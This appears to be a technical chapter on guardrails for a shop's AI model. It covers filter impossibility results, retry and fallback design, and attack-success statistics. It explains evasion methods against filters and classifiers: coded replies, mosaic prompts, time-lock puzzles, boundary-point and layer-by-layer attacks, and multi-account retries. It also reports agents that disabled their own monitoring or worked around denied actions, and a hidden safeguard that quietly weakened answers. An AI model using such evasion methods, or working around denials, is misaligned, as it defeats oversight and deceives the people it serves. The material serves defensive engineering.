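Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, had already applied Rice's theorem to filters on language models. They acknowledged that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and output, and gave another argument that holds for replies of limited length.

A user can tell a model to write "The kettle is blue" in place of a forbidden sentence. A filter that receives only the reply can't distinguish the coded message from a remark about a kettle. For any permitted text and any forbidden one, there is a code that swaps them. If the policy forbids every text that its reader can decode into something forbidden, and the filter doesn't know which codes the reader has, then any reply might be forbidden. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that such a policy must permit everything or nothing.

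Amer and colleagues' result that a perfect filter exists whenever outputs have a length limit applies to a fixed set of forbidden texts. It does not contradict the result of Glukhov and colleagues, for whom the same text can be harmless to one reader and forbidden to another.

The argument also assumes that the model can apply any code accurately and that the filter judges the reply alone. In *Position*, the later version of the paper, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the result doesn't cover checks that receive the input and output together. An exchange classifier, which is one such check, might recognise the request to use a code. They also leave out methods that use a model's internal activations, because they doubt that such methods can offer guarantees.

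The user must also be able to decode the answer. An honest customer can't use a coded reply, so the argument applies to people who are deliberately trying to extract something. The shop can make this harder by limiting what the model may write. A refund record with two numbers has far less room for a hidden message than a paragraph. The strictest limit is a fixed list of approved replies, which Glukhov and colleagues discuss as an option that would severely restrict what the model can do.

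### Harmful results from permitted answers

Even a perfect filter can't stop someone from combining permitted answers into something forbidden. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. A user asks for harmless parts in separate conversations, the filter correctly passes each one, and the user puts them together elsewhere. The attackers in Cisco Talos's logs divided their work in a similar way.

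Even if a filter permits only two replies, such as "yes" and "no", each reply can convey one bit of information. A model that has a ten-character password and cooperates could leak it in 80 replies, at eight bits per character. Keeping the password out of the model's context is therefore safer than restricting its replies.

Glukhov and colleagues also note that this argument has limits, because the user has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. A model that supplies the letters of the alphabet has supplied every part of any forbidden text, but the user has learned nothing new. The more of the structure a user must already know, the less the model contributes, so the risk has to be judged case by case.

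A user's total refunds are easier to control than the total information they gather. Ten $40 refunds all pass through the shop's payment system, where a monitor can add them up, but nobody can track everything a user has learned from several accounts or from different companies' models.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

The remaining argument is about speed. Companies want a filter to use much less compute than the model it protects, so the model can work out things that the filter can't. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about this gap using time-lock puzzles, which take little work to create but a large, fixed amount of work to solve.

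The standard puzzle asks the solver to start with a number and square it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time:

solution = r^(2^t) mod n

In a small example, r = 2, n = 55 and t = 1,000,000. As far as anyone knows, a solver who can't factor n has to do the million squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help. The puzzle's creator knows that 55 = 5 × 11, and can replace the enormous exponent with its remainder after division by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40. That remainder is 16, and computing 2¹⁶ modulo 55 takes only four squarings, which give 4, 16, 36 and then the solution, 31. Anyone can factor 55, so real puzzles use a product of two very large primes.

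Ball and colleagues show that, if time-lock puzzles exist, there are models for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from ordinary ones. In the proof, a time-lock puzzle hides a harmful request inside a prompt that looks innocent, and the model has enough time to solve the puzzle but the filter doesn't. The user and the model don't need to share a secret to hide the request this way.

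The model in the proof is built to look for puzzles and obey any instructions it finds in them. Ball and colleagues accept that this model "may exhibit contrived behavior", but argue that a filter designed without access to a model's internals should work for any model, including this one. That is a fair objection to a universal guarantee, but it doesn't show that the shop's own model has the same weakness. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the theorem when it concludes that there will always be a way through whatever protections a company builds.

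The gap also exists in more ordinary forms. In small tests reported in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), two small filters generally missed more harmful requests when the requests took extra computation to read.

An output check can still help after an input check has failed, because the model's answer may be in plain text. Ball and colleagues' second theorem applies to output filters, even those with more computing power than the model. But it assumes that the harm is not apparent from the answer and may take far more time to work out than either the model or the filter has. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They note that building a filter is trivial if harm is easy to recognise in the output.

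They conclude that companies must invest at least as much in safety as in capability. This may be true for a guarantee against every possible attack, but a filter that uses little compute can still stop most real ones, as Anthropic's cascade of an activation probe and a classifier did when people tried to break it. The theorem about input filters also doesn't cover the probe, because the probe uses the results of the model's own computation. If the model solves a puzzle that hides a request, its activations might reveal the request, although nobody has proved that a probe would detect it.

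### Wording a requirement

A shop might write into a contract that its assistant must never give harmful advice. No supplier can guarantee this by inspecting text, because the rule depends on what the advice means and what people do with it. Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate instead, for a named pattern of use and a named adversary, along with who reviews the mistakes. For the rule against promising free replacements, the requirement might read:

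- On a random sample of last month's conversations, the check misses at most 5% of forbidden promises and wrongly blocks at most 2 in 1,000 permitted replies.
- A tester with an ordinary customer account, who doesn't know the check's threshold, obtains at most one forbidden promise in 200 attempts.
- A manager reviews every complaint about a blocked reply within one working day.

The shop can measure whether a product meets the first two conditions. It can still say that it never issues refunds above $50 without approval, as long as every refund passes through the tool-call check.

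The limit on wrongly blocked replies matters for safety as well as convenience. Amer and colleagues argue that withholding permitted information can be dangerous. For example, if the shop's filter blocked every mention of electric shocks, it would also block a warning to unplug the cracked kettle.

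## After a check fails: retries, re-asks and fallback models

Suppose the shop's output check rejects a draft reply because it promises a free replacement, which the shop never offers. The customer is still waiting, so the application needs a next step. It could:

- stop, and show the customer a fixed message or pass the case to staff
- sample again, by sending the same request to the same model, whose wording usually varies from one run to the next
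- re-ask, by sending the model the reason for the rejection along with the request
- repair the draft in code, for example by deleting the sentence with the promise
- fall back, by sending the request to another model.

The right choice depends on what failed. If a refund record has "forty" where the payment service needs a number, the amount is probably right and the model only has to rewrite it as a number. But if an input check has flagged a customer's message as a threat, a new draft can't fix the problem because the message will be the same.

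### Re-ask loops in two libraries

Guardrails AI, a library for validating model outputs, lets the developer choose in advance what happens when each validator fails. Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions* illustrates the settings with a validator that rejects any text containing one of two swear words. If the model writes "damn you!", the result depends on the setting:

| Setting | What the application gets |
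|---|---|
| reask | A new answer, written after the model receives an error message listing the banned words |
| fix | "you!", because code deletes the banned word |
| refrain | Nothing |
| exception | An error, which the developer's own code has to handle |
| noop | "damn you!", with the failure recorded in a log |

A combined setting repairs the answer first, checks the repaired version, and re-asks only if that fails too. The developer sets the maximum number of re-asks.

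"You!" passes the validator but is no better as a reply to a customer. Repairs are riskier still when money is involved. Suppose code lowers any refund above $50 to $50. If the model mistakenly proposes $400 for a customer who is owed $10, the repair replaces an obvious error with a $50 refund that looks plausible but is still too high.

According to Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation*, only the exception and noop settings work with streamed replies. The page also recommends moving from re-asks and fixes to exceptions as an application becomes more complex, so that the developer's code can handle each kind of failure differently. The shop could re-ask after a formatting error but stop and alert staff if a draft contains another customer's address.

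Instructor, a Python library, gets structured records out of language models. Instructor's *Retry Mechanisms* describes its loop in four steps, which would handle the badly written refund as follows:

1. The model writes "forty" in the amount field, and Instructor captures the validation error.
2. Instructor turns the error into feedback, such as "amount must be a whole number".
3. It adds the feedback to the prompt.
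4. The model tries again and writes 40.

Instructor's *Retry Logic with Tenacity* recommends two or three attempts for validation errors and always setting a stopping point. Setting "max_retries" to 2 allows three attempts, because the first one doesn't count as a retry. The software that connects to the model's provider also has a "max_retries" setting, which controls how many times it resends a request after a network failure or an overload.

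Developers can also cap the number of tokens that retries use. Instructor checks this cap only after an attempt has failed, so the last call can exceed it. If the answer from that call passes validation, the application still receives it.

Putting Instructor's retry loop inside another loop can multiply the attempts, because each pass of the outer loop starts a new set. Three passes of three attempts allow nine in total. The payment should stay outside any such loop, because if the payment service sends $40 but its confirmation gets lost, the loop could send another $40.

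### What a retry loop does to errors

Each retry gives a good answer another chance to reach the customer, but it also gives a bad answer another chance to get past the check. Let q be the chance that an answer is bad, m the chance that the check misses a bad answer, and f the chance that it rejects a good one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that any one attempt passes is:

a = qm + (1 − q)(1 − f)

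The first attempt delivers a bad answer with probability qm. The application makes a second attempt only if the first fails, which has probability 1 − a, so the second attempt adds (1 − a)qm. The third adds (1 − a)²qm, and so on. Over at most k attempts, the total is:

P(bad answer delivered) = (qm / a) · (1 − (1 − a)^k)

Suppose the check misses 20% of bad answers and rejects 2% of good ones. The table compares ordinary requests, where 10% of drafts are bad, with hostile requests, where the customer's wording makes 95% of drafts promise a free replacement.

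| Maximum attempts | Ordinary: bad delivered | Ordinary: good delivered | Hostile: bad delivered | Hostile: good delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 88.2% | 19% | 5% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 97.7% | 44% | 11% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 97.8% | 74% | 19% |

Three attempts are worth allowing for ordinary requests, because the share of customers who get no answer falls from 9.8% to 0.1% while bad answers barely increase. But the same loop more than doubles an attacker's chance of success, and the nine attempts allowed by the nested loops would raise that chance to 73%.

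The customer gets these extra tries with a single message, because the application keeps generating drafts until one passes or it reaches the retry limit. A cap on messages per customer wouldn't count the extra drafts.

Repeated rejections are evidence that a request is hostile. If 1% of requests are hostile and the error rates above apply, one rejection raises the probability that a request is hostile from 1% to 7%, a second raises it to 38%, and a third to 83%. This is a good reason to stop after one or two retries, since most ordinary requests will have succeeded by then.

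The figures for ordinary requests also assume that all requests are equally difficult. Suppose instead that one request in ten always leads to a bad draft and the others never do. A single attempt delivers a bad answer 2.0% of the time, but three attempts deliver one 4.9% of the time, because the retries go almost entirely to the difficult requests. If the check gives every draft for a particular request the same verdict, however, retrying changes nothing. The shop can learn which case is closer to its own by having staff review a sample of replies that passed at the first attempt and a sample that passed on a retry.

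### When the model receives the reason

In a re-ask, the attempts are no longer independent, because the model writes the second answer in response to the check's objection. With separate error rates for each attempt, the chance of delivering a bad answer within two attempts is:

q₁m₁ + (1 − a₁)q₂m₂

Telling the model why its first answer failed often lowers q₂, the chance that the second answer is bad. For example, the model will usually return a whole number if the error message asks for one. But the explanation can also raise m₂, the chance that the check misses a bad second answer, because it tells the model something about what the check looks for.

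Suppose the shop's check bans the phrase "free replacement" and the error message quotes it. The model might then offer a new kettle "at no charge", which passes. If half of the second answers keep the promise in some form and the check misses 90% of those, the chance of delivering a bad answer is 6.4%, compared with 2.2% for two independent attempts. Rewording the sentence is a natural response to the error message, so this can happen without any intent to deceive.

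An example in the Instructor documentation shows how a re-ask can also encourage a model to make up a value. The input text is "John is -5 years old", and the validator accepts only ages from 0 to 150. An accurate copy of the age therefore always fails, and only an age the text doesn't support, such as 5, can pass. Here the developer should want the re-ask loop to fail, so that a person can look at the original text.

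Another of Instructor's examples requires each claim to come with a quotation, and code checks that the quotation appears in the source. If it doesn't, the code reports this to the model in an error message. The model can then pass by quoting a sentence from the source that has nothing to do with the claim. For the shop, "Customers may return unopened kettles within 30 days" would pass as the quotation for a promise of free postage. A second check of whether the quotation supports the claim would help, particularly if its criteria don't appear in the error message.

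Sometimes only the customer can supply the missing information. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, which compare a reply with a policy written as logic, return their findings, and the application handles the next step. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* describes two options, rewriting an invalid reply and asking a clarifying question. If a refund depends on whether the customer opened the inner box, asking is better than retrying until one of the model's guesses passes the check.

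### Sending the request to another model

A fallback also gives the request another attempt, but with a different model. Anthropic offers this for requests that its own safety classifiers decline. Suppose the shop's assistant runs on Claude Opus 5, and a customer forwards an email containing code that the cybersecurity classifier flags. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes what follows:

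1. The API, the interface through which the shop's software calls the model, returns a normal response instead of an error. The response gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping and usually names a category, in this case "cyber".
2. If the developer has turned on default routing, the API doesn't stop there. It runs the same request on the model that Anthropic recommends for that category. If there is no recommended model, the refusal stands.
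3. The final response names the model that answered and marks where one model took over from the other.
4. For about an hour, the API sends later turns of the conversation straight to the fallback model, without trying Opus 5 first.

Developers can instead choose up to three fallback models, so they can use only models they have tested. They have to turn fallback on, whereas Anthropic's own apps switch models automatically unless the user turns this off.

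Routing differs by model and subject. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Opus 5 falls back to Opus 4.8 for higher-risk cybersecurity requests but answers biology questions itself, under safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's. The more capable Opus 5.5 falls back to Opus 5 for dual-use biology such as virology. Both block attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, with no fallback.

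Falling back to a weaker model makes sense when the danger depends on the model's ability. A weaker model can give less help with an exploit or a pathogen, and it still has its own safety systems. This reasoning doesn't apply to most of the shop's rules, because a weaker model can promise a free replacement just as well. If the shop's own check blocks such a promise, sending the request to a weaker model is just another retry.

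A classifier can also stop an answer partway through. If no fallback is set up, Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text. With a fallback, if the application streams its replies, the fallback model continues from the partial text, which the customer may already have read. If the application doesn't stream, the API drops the partial text and the fallback model answers from scratch. Because a streamed reply can contain text from two models, the shop's output check should inspect the whole reply, not just the second part.

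Sending later turns straight to the fallback model avoids repeating an attempt that would probably fail again. But one flagged message can then leave the customer with a weaker model for later, harmless questions. Developers can't rely on the switch lasting, because Anthropic warns that the API may try the original model again at any time. In Anthropic's apps, users can switch back manually, but the classifier may flag the conversation again if the original request is still in it.

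The classifiers review everything the model reads, including files, search results and remembered information, so a request can fall back because of "content you didn't type". An email from a stranger could change which model handles the rest of a conversation. Before turning on fallback, the shop should also run its prompt-injection tests on the fallback model. Limits in the refund tool apply whichever model is running.

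Only a classifier's decision triggers fallback. If the original model is overloaded, the API returns an error, and if the fallback model is overloaded, the application gets the original refusal. The guarded model can also refuse in ordinary prose, which Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists as a separate kind of refusal. The API treats that refusal as a finished answer, so fallback doesn't run.

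Calls made from inside a tool need their own fallback settings, and so do background jobs. Anthropic recommends recording every refusal and every answer from a fallback model, then raising an alert if the two counts diverge. Ordinary error monitoring would miss this because refusals don't count as errors. Resending a declined request to the same model usually brings another refusal, and Anthropic charges for some refusals, partly to discourage probing.

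### Test scores that mix two models

Fallback makes a model harder to evaluate. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, independent testers found that its classifiers declined many of their questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, describes how they handled these refusals. The API returned a refusal unless testers had turned on fallback. Claude Code automatically passed flagged prompts to Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so testers had to search the logs to find which model had answered.

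Vals AI, a company that tests models, published two sets of scores for Fable 5. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 declined, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond and ranked second. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th.

Neither figure measures Fable 5's scientific ability. The first includes another model's answers, and the second counts a classifier's decision as a wrong answer. If both scores come from the same answers, the 37.6-point difference between them is the share of questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly. Fable 5 must have declined at least that many, so it answered at most 62.4% of the questions and got at least 89% of those right. Even this rough bound isn't directly comparable with another model's score on the full test, because the declined questions were probably concentrated in biology and chemistry.

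A broad average can hide refusals and the use of a fallback model. On the Vals Index, which combines several benchmarks, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Artificial Analysis, another testing company, published only a blended score, which put Fable 5 first on its index with Opus 4.8 answering about 8% of the tasks.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for agents, separates out the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of these, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. On tasks where Opus 4.8 had taken over, the pass rate was 17.6%. Separating the tasks gives a fairer comparison of the models' abilities, as long as every model's score covers the same tasks. The combined result is more relevant to a customer who will use the product with its classifiers on.

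These results also go out of date quickly, because a company can retrain its classifiers without changing the model's name. Anthropic made Fable 5's biology classifier much less restrictive in August 2026, so a tester who repeated the GPQA run afterwards would probably get a smaller gap.

Inspect, the testing framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), now records which model produced each answer. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that a refusal otherwise usually scores zero, so it looks the same as a failed task. Testers can have the framework report an error instead. They also need to check the retry settings, because one of Inspect's built-in agents retries a refusal three times by default and another doesn't retry at all. Two testers could therefore get different scores from the same model and questions. For a useful comparison, the shop would want the share of its requests that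 fell back, the original model's accuracy on the rest, and the accuracy of the whole service.

### Agents that meet a denied action

An agent has more ways to continue after a failed check than a model that only writes replies. If code denies a $400 refund, the agent might correct the amount to $40, which is what the shop wants, or get around the denial by proposing $400 in store credit. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

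OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox and has to request approval for anything outside it. With Auto-review turned on, a second agent decides on these requests in place of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, when this agent denies a request, Codex receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround or an indirect route. Codex may continue only with a "materially safer alternative", and otherwise has to stop and ask the user.

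That instruction is only text in a prompt, so Codex also counts denials in code. It ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. Any other result resets the consecutive count, so the second limit covers an agent whose denied requests are mixed with acceptable ones. If a review times out, Codex tells the agent that the timeout doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

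*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how rarely denials occur in OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. These proportions vary with the kind of work, but they suggest that explaining a denial is often enough for useful work to continue.

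Like a re-ask, the explanation gives the agent information it could use to get past the reviewer. OpenAI monitors for this and cites it as the reason for stopping after repeated denials. The retry formula shows why denials need a limit. The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent was overeager, for example by weakening security settings. If its misses were independent, an agent that kept proposing such actions would get at least one through 26% of the time in three attempts and 64% of the time in ten. An agent that learned from each denial could do better.

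Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the reviewer and that it never examines actions inside the sandbox. The reviewer also judges one request at a time. OpenAI has built another monitor that follows the agent's whole session for signs that the agent is getting around a restriction, and can pause the session and alert the user. This could catch a workaround made up of steps that each look acceptable.

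After repeated denials, a person usually has to decide whether to allow the action. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, returns to permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users approve nearly all such prompts, so one that shows only the latest command would add little protection. It should also list the denied attempts and why each was denied.

In Codex, a user can select a recently denied action and approve it for one retry. The approval covers only that exact action. The reviewer then checks the action again with the user's decision as context, and can still refuse it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

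The shop can enforce a final denial by attaching it to the order instead of the exact tool call. If its code denies a refund on order 5518 because the money would go to a new card, any later refund, store credit or replacement for that order would wait for staff, who would get the customer's messages and every denied proposal. A simple formatting error shouldn't trigger this hold, since one re-ask will usually fix it.

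## Repeated attempts: how retries find gaps and how to limit them

Suppose a customer wants the shop's assistant to promise a free replacement, and the output check blocks the promise. The customer can ask again, and each attempt is another chance to succeed because the model varies its wording and the check makes mistakes. The customer can also use the responses to earlier attempts to adjust the next one, and someone who does this is called an adaptive attacker.

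### More chances

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so if attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.1%, one attempt looks hopeless, but 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. To find when the odds become even, set (1 − p)^n equal to ½ and solve for n:

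n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p) = ln 0.5 / ln 0.999 ≈ 693

For small p this is roughly 0.69 / p, so a check that misses half as many attacks only doubles the number of attempts an attacker needs.

Retrying doesn't help if p is zero. For example, if code correctly refuses every automatic refund above $50, a request for a $400 refund will fail no matter how many times it is sent.

The formula also assumes that every request has the same chance. Suppose half of all forbidden requests never succeed and the other half succeed 0.2% of the time. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance of success within 1,000 attempts, for a request picked at random, is:

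½ × 0 + ½ × (1 − 0.998^1000) = 43%

No number of attempts can raise this above 50%. The average also understates the risk for requests that can succeed, which reach a 50% chance of success after 347 attempts instead of 693.

### Measured success by number of attempts

Repeated attempts have been a standard test of safeguards since at least 2024, when Hughes and colleagues published *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. In Best-of-N sampling, an attacker submits many randomly varied versions of a request and succeeds if any one of them works.

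Some AI companies now publish attack success rates for more than one attempt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes a prompt injection test by Gray Swan, an outside testing partner, which measured the chance that an attacker finds a working attack within a given number of attempts. After one attempt, it was 0.1% for Mythos 5, the earlier Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. After 100 attempts, it was 4.8%, 6.1% and 9.6% respectively.

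If p were exactly 0.1%, the formula would give 9.5% after 100 attempts. But a rounded 0.1% could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, which would give between 4.9% and 13.9%. Three models with the same rounded rate for one attempt can therefore differ by a factor of two after 100 attempts.

For that test, Gray Swan chose attacks that had already worked on several models. Anthropic also used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which improves with practice. Shade had practised against earlier models on the same 40 coding scenarios that Anthropic used in the test, and it made 200 attempts at each. The last column of the table applies the formula to the average success rate, as if every scenario were equally difficult.

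| Model | Extra safeguards | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken, of 40 | Expected if equally difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, with thinking | No | 0.45% | 8 | 24 |
| Mythos 5, with thinking | Yes | 0.41% | 11 | 22 |
| Opus 4.8, with thinking | No | 7.03% | 23 | 40 |
| Opus 4.8, with thinking | Yes | 2.09% | 15 | 39 |
| Sonnet 4.6, without thinking | No | 45.26% | 40 | 40 |
| Sonnet 4.6, without thinking | Yes | 8.70% | 40 | 40 |

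Without the extra safeguards, about 36 of 8,000 attempts against Mythos 5 succeeded, all in eight scenarios. The success rate in those eight was roughly 2%, which gives an even chance of at least one success after about 30 attempts. In each of the other 32 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed. A company that planned around the 0.45% average would therefore overestimate the risk for most of its tasks and underestimate it for a few. With the safeguards, attempts succeeded in 11 scenarios instead of eight, but the increase is probably due to chance, since Anthropic traces it to scenarios that went from no successes in 200 attempts to one.

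Even a good check may achieve little against a persistent attacker. In the Sonnet 4.6 tests, the safeguards stopped about four fifths of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but Shade still succeeded at least once in every scenario. Shade had practised on Sonnet 4.6 itself, so its success rates are higher than they would be against an unfamiliar model.

An older result has a similar plateau. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a computer-use test succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every scenario had been equally difficult, the rate without safeguards would have reached 98% after only 20 attempts. Newer models do much better. In the June 2026 system card's computer-use test, 0.82% of attempts on Mythos 5 succeeded without safeguards, and attacks succeeded at least once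 in 4 of the 14 scenarios.

Anthropic describes these tests as generous to the attacker. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how the target is set up, so they can't practise on the same scenarios. Each extra attempt also makes detection more likely, but only if someone is counting the attempts.

### More information

An attacker who learns from failures can need far fewer attempts than one who varies requests at random. Several features of a response can help, and hiding any of them has a cost:

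| Signal | What an attacker can learn | Cost of hiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Block or pass | Whether this attempt worked | Honest users can't tell that a check interfered |
| Category, such as "cyber" | Which policy the attempt triggered | Developers can't choose a suitable fallback or explain the block |
| Score | Whether a blocked attempt came closer to passing | Developers lose a useful number for tuning |
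| Response time | How far the request got before something stopped it | Extra computation and slower refusals |
| Which layer refused | Which check to work on next | Faults become harder to trace |

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot. Suppose the shop keeps its automatic refund limit secret, and a customer knows only that it is a whole number of dollars from $1 to $128. The customer can find it with seven well-chosen requests, because each answer can halve the remaining range. This does the shop little harm, since knowing the limit doesn't help anyone exceed it. A classifier's boundary is more sensitive, because someone who finds wording just inside it may be able to get a forbidden request through.

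Visible scores make that search easier. If the blocking threshold is 0.6, messages that score 0.9 and 0.7 are both blocked, but someone who can see the scores knows the second came closer to passing. The shop should therefore log scores but leave them out of its responses to customers.

Hiding scores isn't enough to stop repeated attempts. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) showed that an automated attack could get past classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI when its only feedback was whether each attempt had been flagged. The attack needed about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifier and 800,000 against OpenAI's. It also took months to develop, and Davies and colleagues note that Anthropic's system is meant to resist less skilled people who can make fewer queries. The attempts raised many flags, but the researchers used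 accounts that were exempt from bans. They expect that the flags would probably have led to bans on ordinary accounts.

Knowing which layer refused can help an attacker even more. Suppose a request has to pass three checks, and a random variation gets past each one 1% of the time, independently. An attacker who learns only that the whole attempt failed needs about a million attempts on average. One who can find a way past each check separately and then combine the solutions needs about 300. In practice, the solutions often interfere with each other, so the saving is usually smaller. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found that attacking a pipeline layer by layer could defeat a combination of checks that had stopped every attack designed for the model alone.

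An attacker may also be able to practise outside the shop's system. If the shop uses a freely downloadable classifier with its default settings, anyone can run a copy and make unlimited attempts that the shop never records. McKenzie and colleagues advise companies to train their safeguard models on private data and not to release those models or close relatives of them. A shop that can't train its own classifier could at least keep its choice private, though this only slows down an attacker who can guess it.

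### Limits, bans and the price of an account

A rate limit caps how many requests one account can make in a given time. At 20 messages a day, a customer with a 0.1% chance per attempt would need 35 days to reach a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. At 1,000 a day, an attack that takes 660,000 queries would last almost two years. A cap low enough to stop a patient attacker also restricts heavy users, such as a business customer with dozens of orders. The cap also has to cover drafts from the application's own retry loop.

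Counting blocked messages is more precise than counting all messages, because honest customers have few messages blocked. Suppose the shop suspends an account for a day after three blocks and sends the case to staff. An attacker with a 0.1% chance per attempt gets only three tries, with a combined 0.3% chance of success. If the check wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages and an honest customer sends 20, the chance of three wrong blocks is about 0.1%. Among 5,000 such customers, the shop would suspend about five by mistake.

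That estimate assumes errors are independent, but in practice false positives tend to fall on the same people, as they did on security professionals using Fable 5. A customer who swears in every sentence might get three blocks in three minutes. Having a person review the case before a permanent ban takes staff time but catches many of these mistakes.

An attacker can get more tries by opening more accounts. With three tries per account, the attacker needs 231 accounts for an even chance of success. Whether this is practical depends on what opening an account requires. If it requires only an email address, a program can create 231 accounts in an afternoon. If the assistant discusses refunds only with customers who have paid for an order, each new account costs the attacker at least the price of an order.

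The shop could connect these attempts across accounts by looking for accounts that share a payment card or delivery address, or that send nearly identical messages within a short time. Sending 400 slight variations of a message is clearly suspicious, even though any one of them may look harmless. Davies and colleagues recommend this kind of batch-level monitoring alongside checks on single exchanges. They suggest analysing requests as they arrive and afterwards, combining several sources of data, and accepting that some individual attempts will succeed.

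This kind of monitoring requires keeping records of what customers write, which reduces their privacy and creates more data to protect. Members of a household share an address, and everyone in an office may appear to use the same internet connection, so one person's behaviour could lock out the others. Suspicious activity is therefore a better reason to ask for more evidence than to impose an automatic ban. Overnight analysis may also find an attack only after it has worked, though for refunds that can still be early enough to stop the next one.

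Identity checks make bans last, because a banned person can't easily return under a new name. Anthropic uses a strong version for Mythos 5, which it offers only to vetted partners. Few companies can vet every user, and people with good reasons for privacy may refuse. The shop could reserve identity checks for refunds above a certain amount.

These limits mainly defend against the search for a working attack, and none of them helps much against an attack that someone has already perfected elsewhere and needs to send only once.

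### Charging for refusals

A model company can also charge for failed attempts. When an Anthropic classifier declines a request before the model has written anything, Anthropic bills for the request if the refusal was about biology, the development of competing AI models, or an attempt to extract the model's private reasoning. It doesn't bill for refusals about cybersecurity or those in its general category of other harms. All declined requests count towards the account's rate limits.

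Anthropic says the policy is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. As of September 2026, it charges only in categories where it measured few false positives, and it says the list may change. The policy is therefore weakest in the categories where honest users complain most, but it would be hard to justify charging security professionals for the classifier's mistakes.

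Charging for refused requests is probably a modest deterrent. If a model costs $5 per million input tokens, a refused request of 400 tokens costs a fifth of a cent, and 660,000 of them cost $1,320. That might deter a casual attacker but not a well-funded group. An honest user who is wrongly refused late in a long session could pay more for that one request than an attacker pays for hundreds of short ones. At the same price, a request that includes 200,000 tokens of earlier conversation costs $1, as much as 500 of the short requests.

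Charging also deters only the person who pays. If a stranger sends thousands of hostile messages to the shop's assistant, Anthropic bills the shop. The shop has to set its own limits on customers and would be wise to set an alert on its daily spending.

### Making refusals look alike

McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals similar in form, whichever layer produced them. For example, when a classifier blocks a request, the system can prompt the guarded model to write the refusal, so that it reads like the model's own. Response time can also reveal which layer refused. If the shop's input check takes 0.4 seconds and the model takes 2 seconds, a refusal after 0.4 seconds must have come from the input check. The researchers therefore suggest running a request through every stage even if an early one has flagged it.

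To hide a refusal, the system can have the model generate a reply even when the input check has blocked the request. If the check blocks 2% of ordinary requests, this adds about 2% to the number of replies the model generates. It adds much more during an attack, when most requests are hostile. The system must also keep tools switched off for blocked requests, or the assistant might issue a refund while generating one of these replies.

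When a classifier refuses a request, Anthropic's API usually returns a short explanation along with the category, and developers can use both to fix a harmless prompt that triggered the classifier. The response also makes clear that a classifier, not the model, declined the request. Anthropic evidently considers giving honest developers this information more important than the protection it would gain by withholding it.

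The shop can record the category and the layer for its staff, but show every customer the same message: "I can't help with that here. You can reach our staff by phone." An honest customer can then call the staff, while an attacker learns only that the attempt failed.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic briefly went further and hid the refusal itself. When it released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, the system card described a safeguard against requests to help develop frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original wording, under which the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic could weaken the answers by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations or lightly retraining part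 of the model. It expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic wanted the restriction because it feared speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. It kept the restriction secret, according to a statement reproduced in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), because a visible safeguard has to withstand probing and so takes longer to build. Anthropic said that hiding the safeguard let it use a narrower target and release the model quickly with very few false positives.

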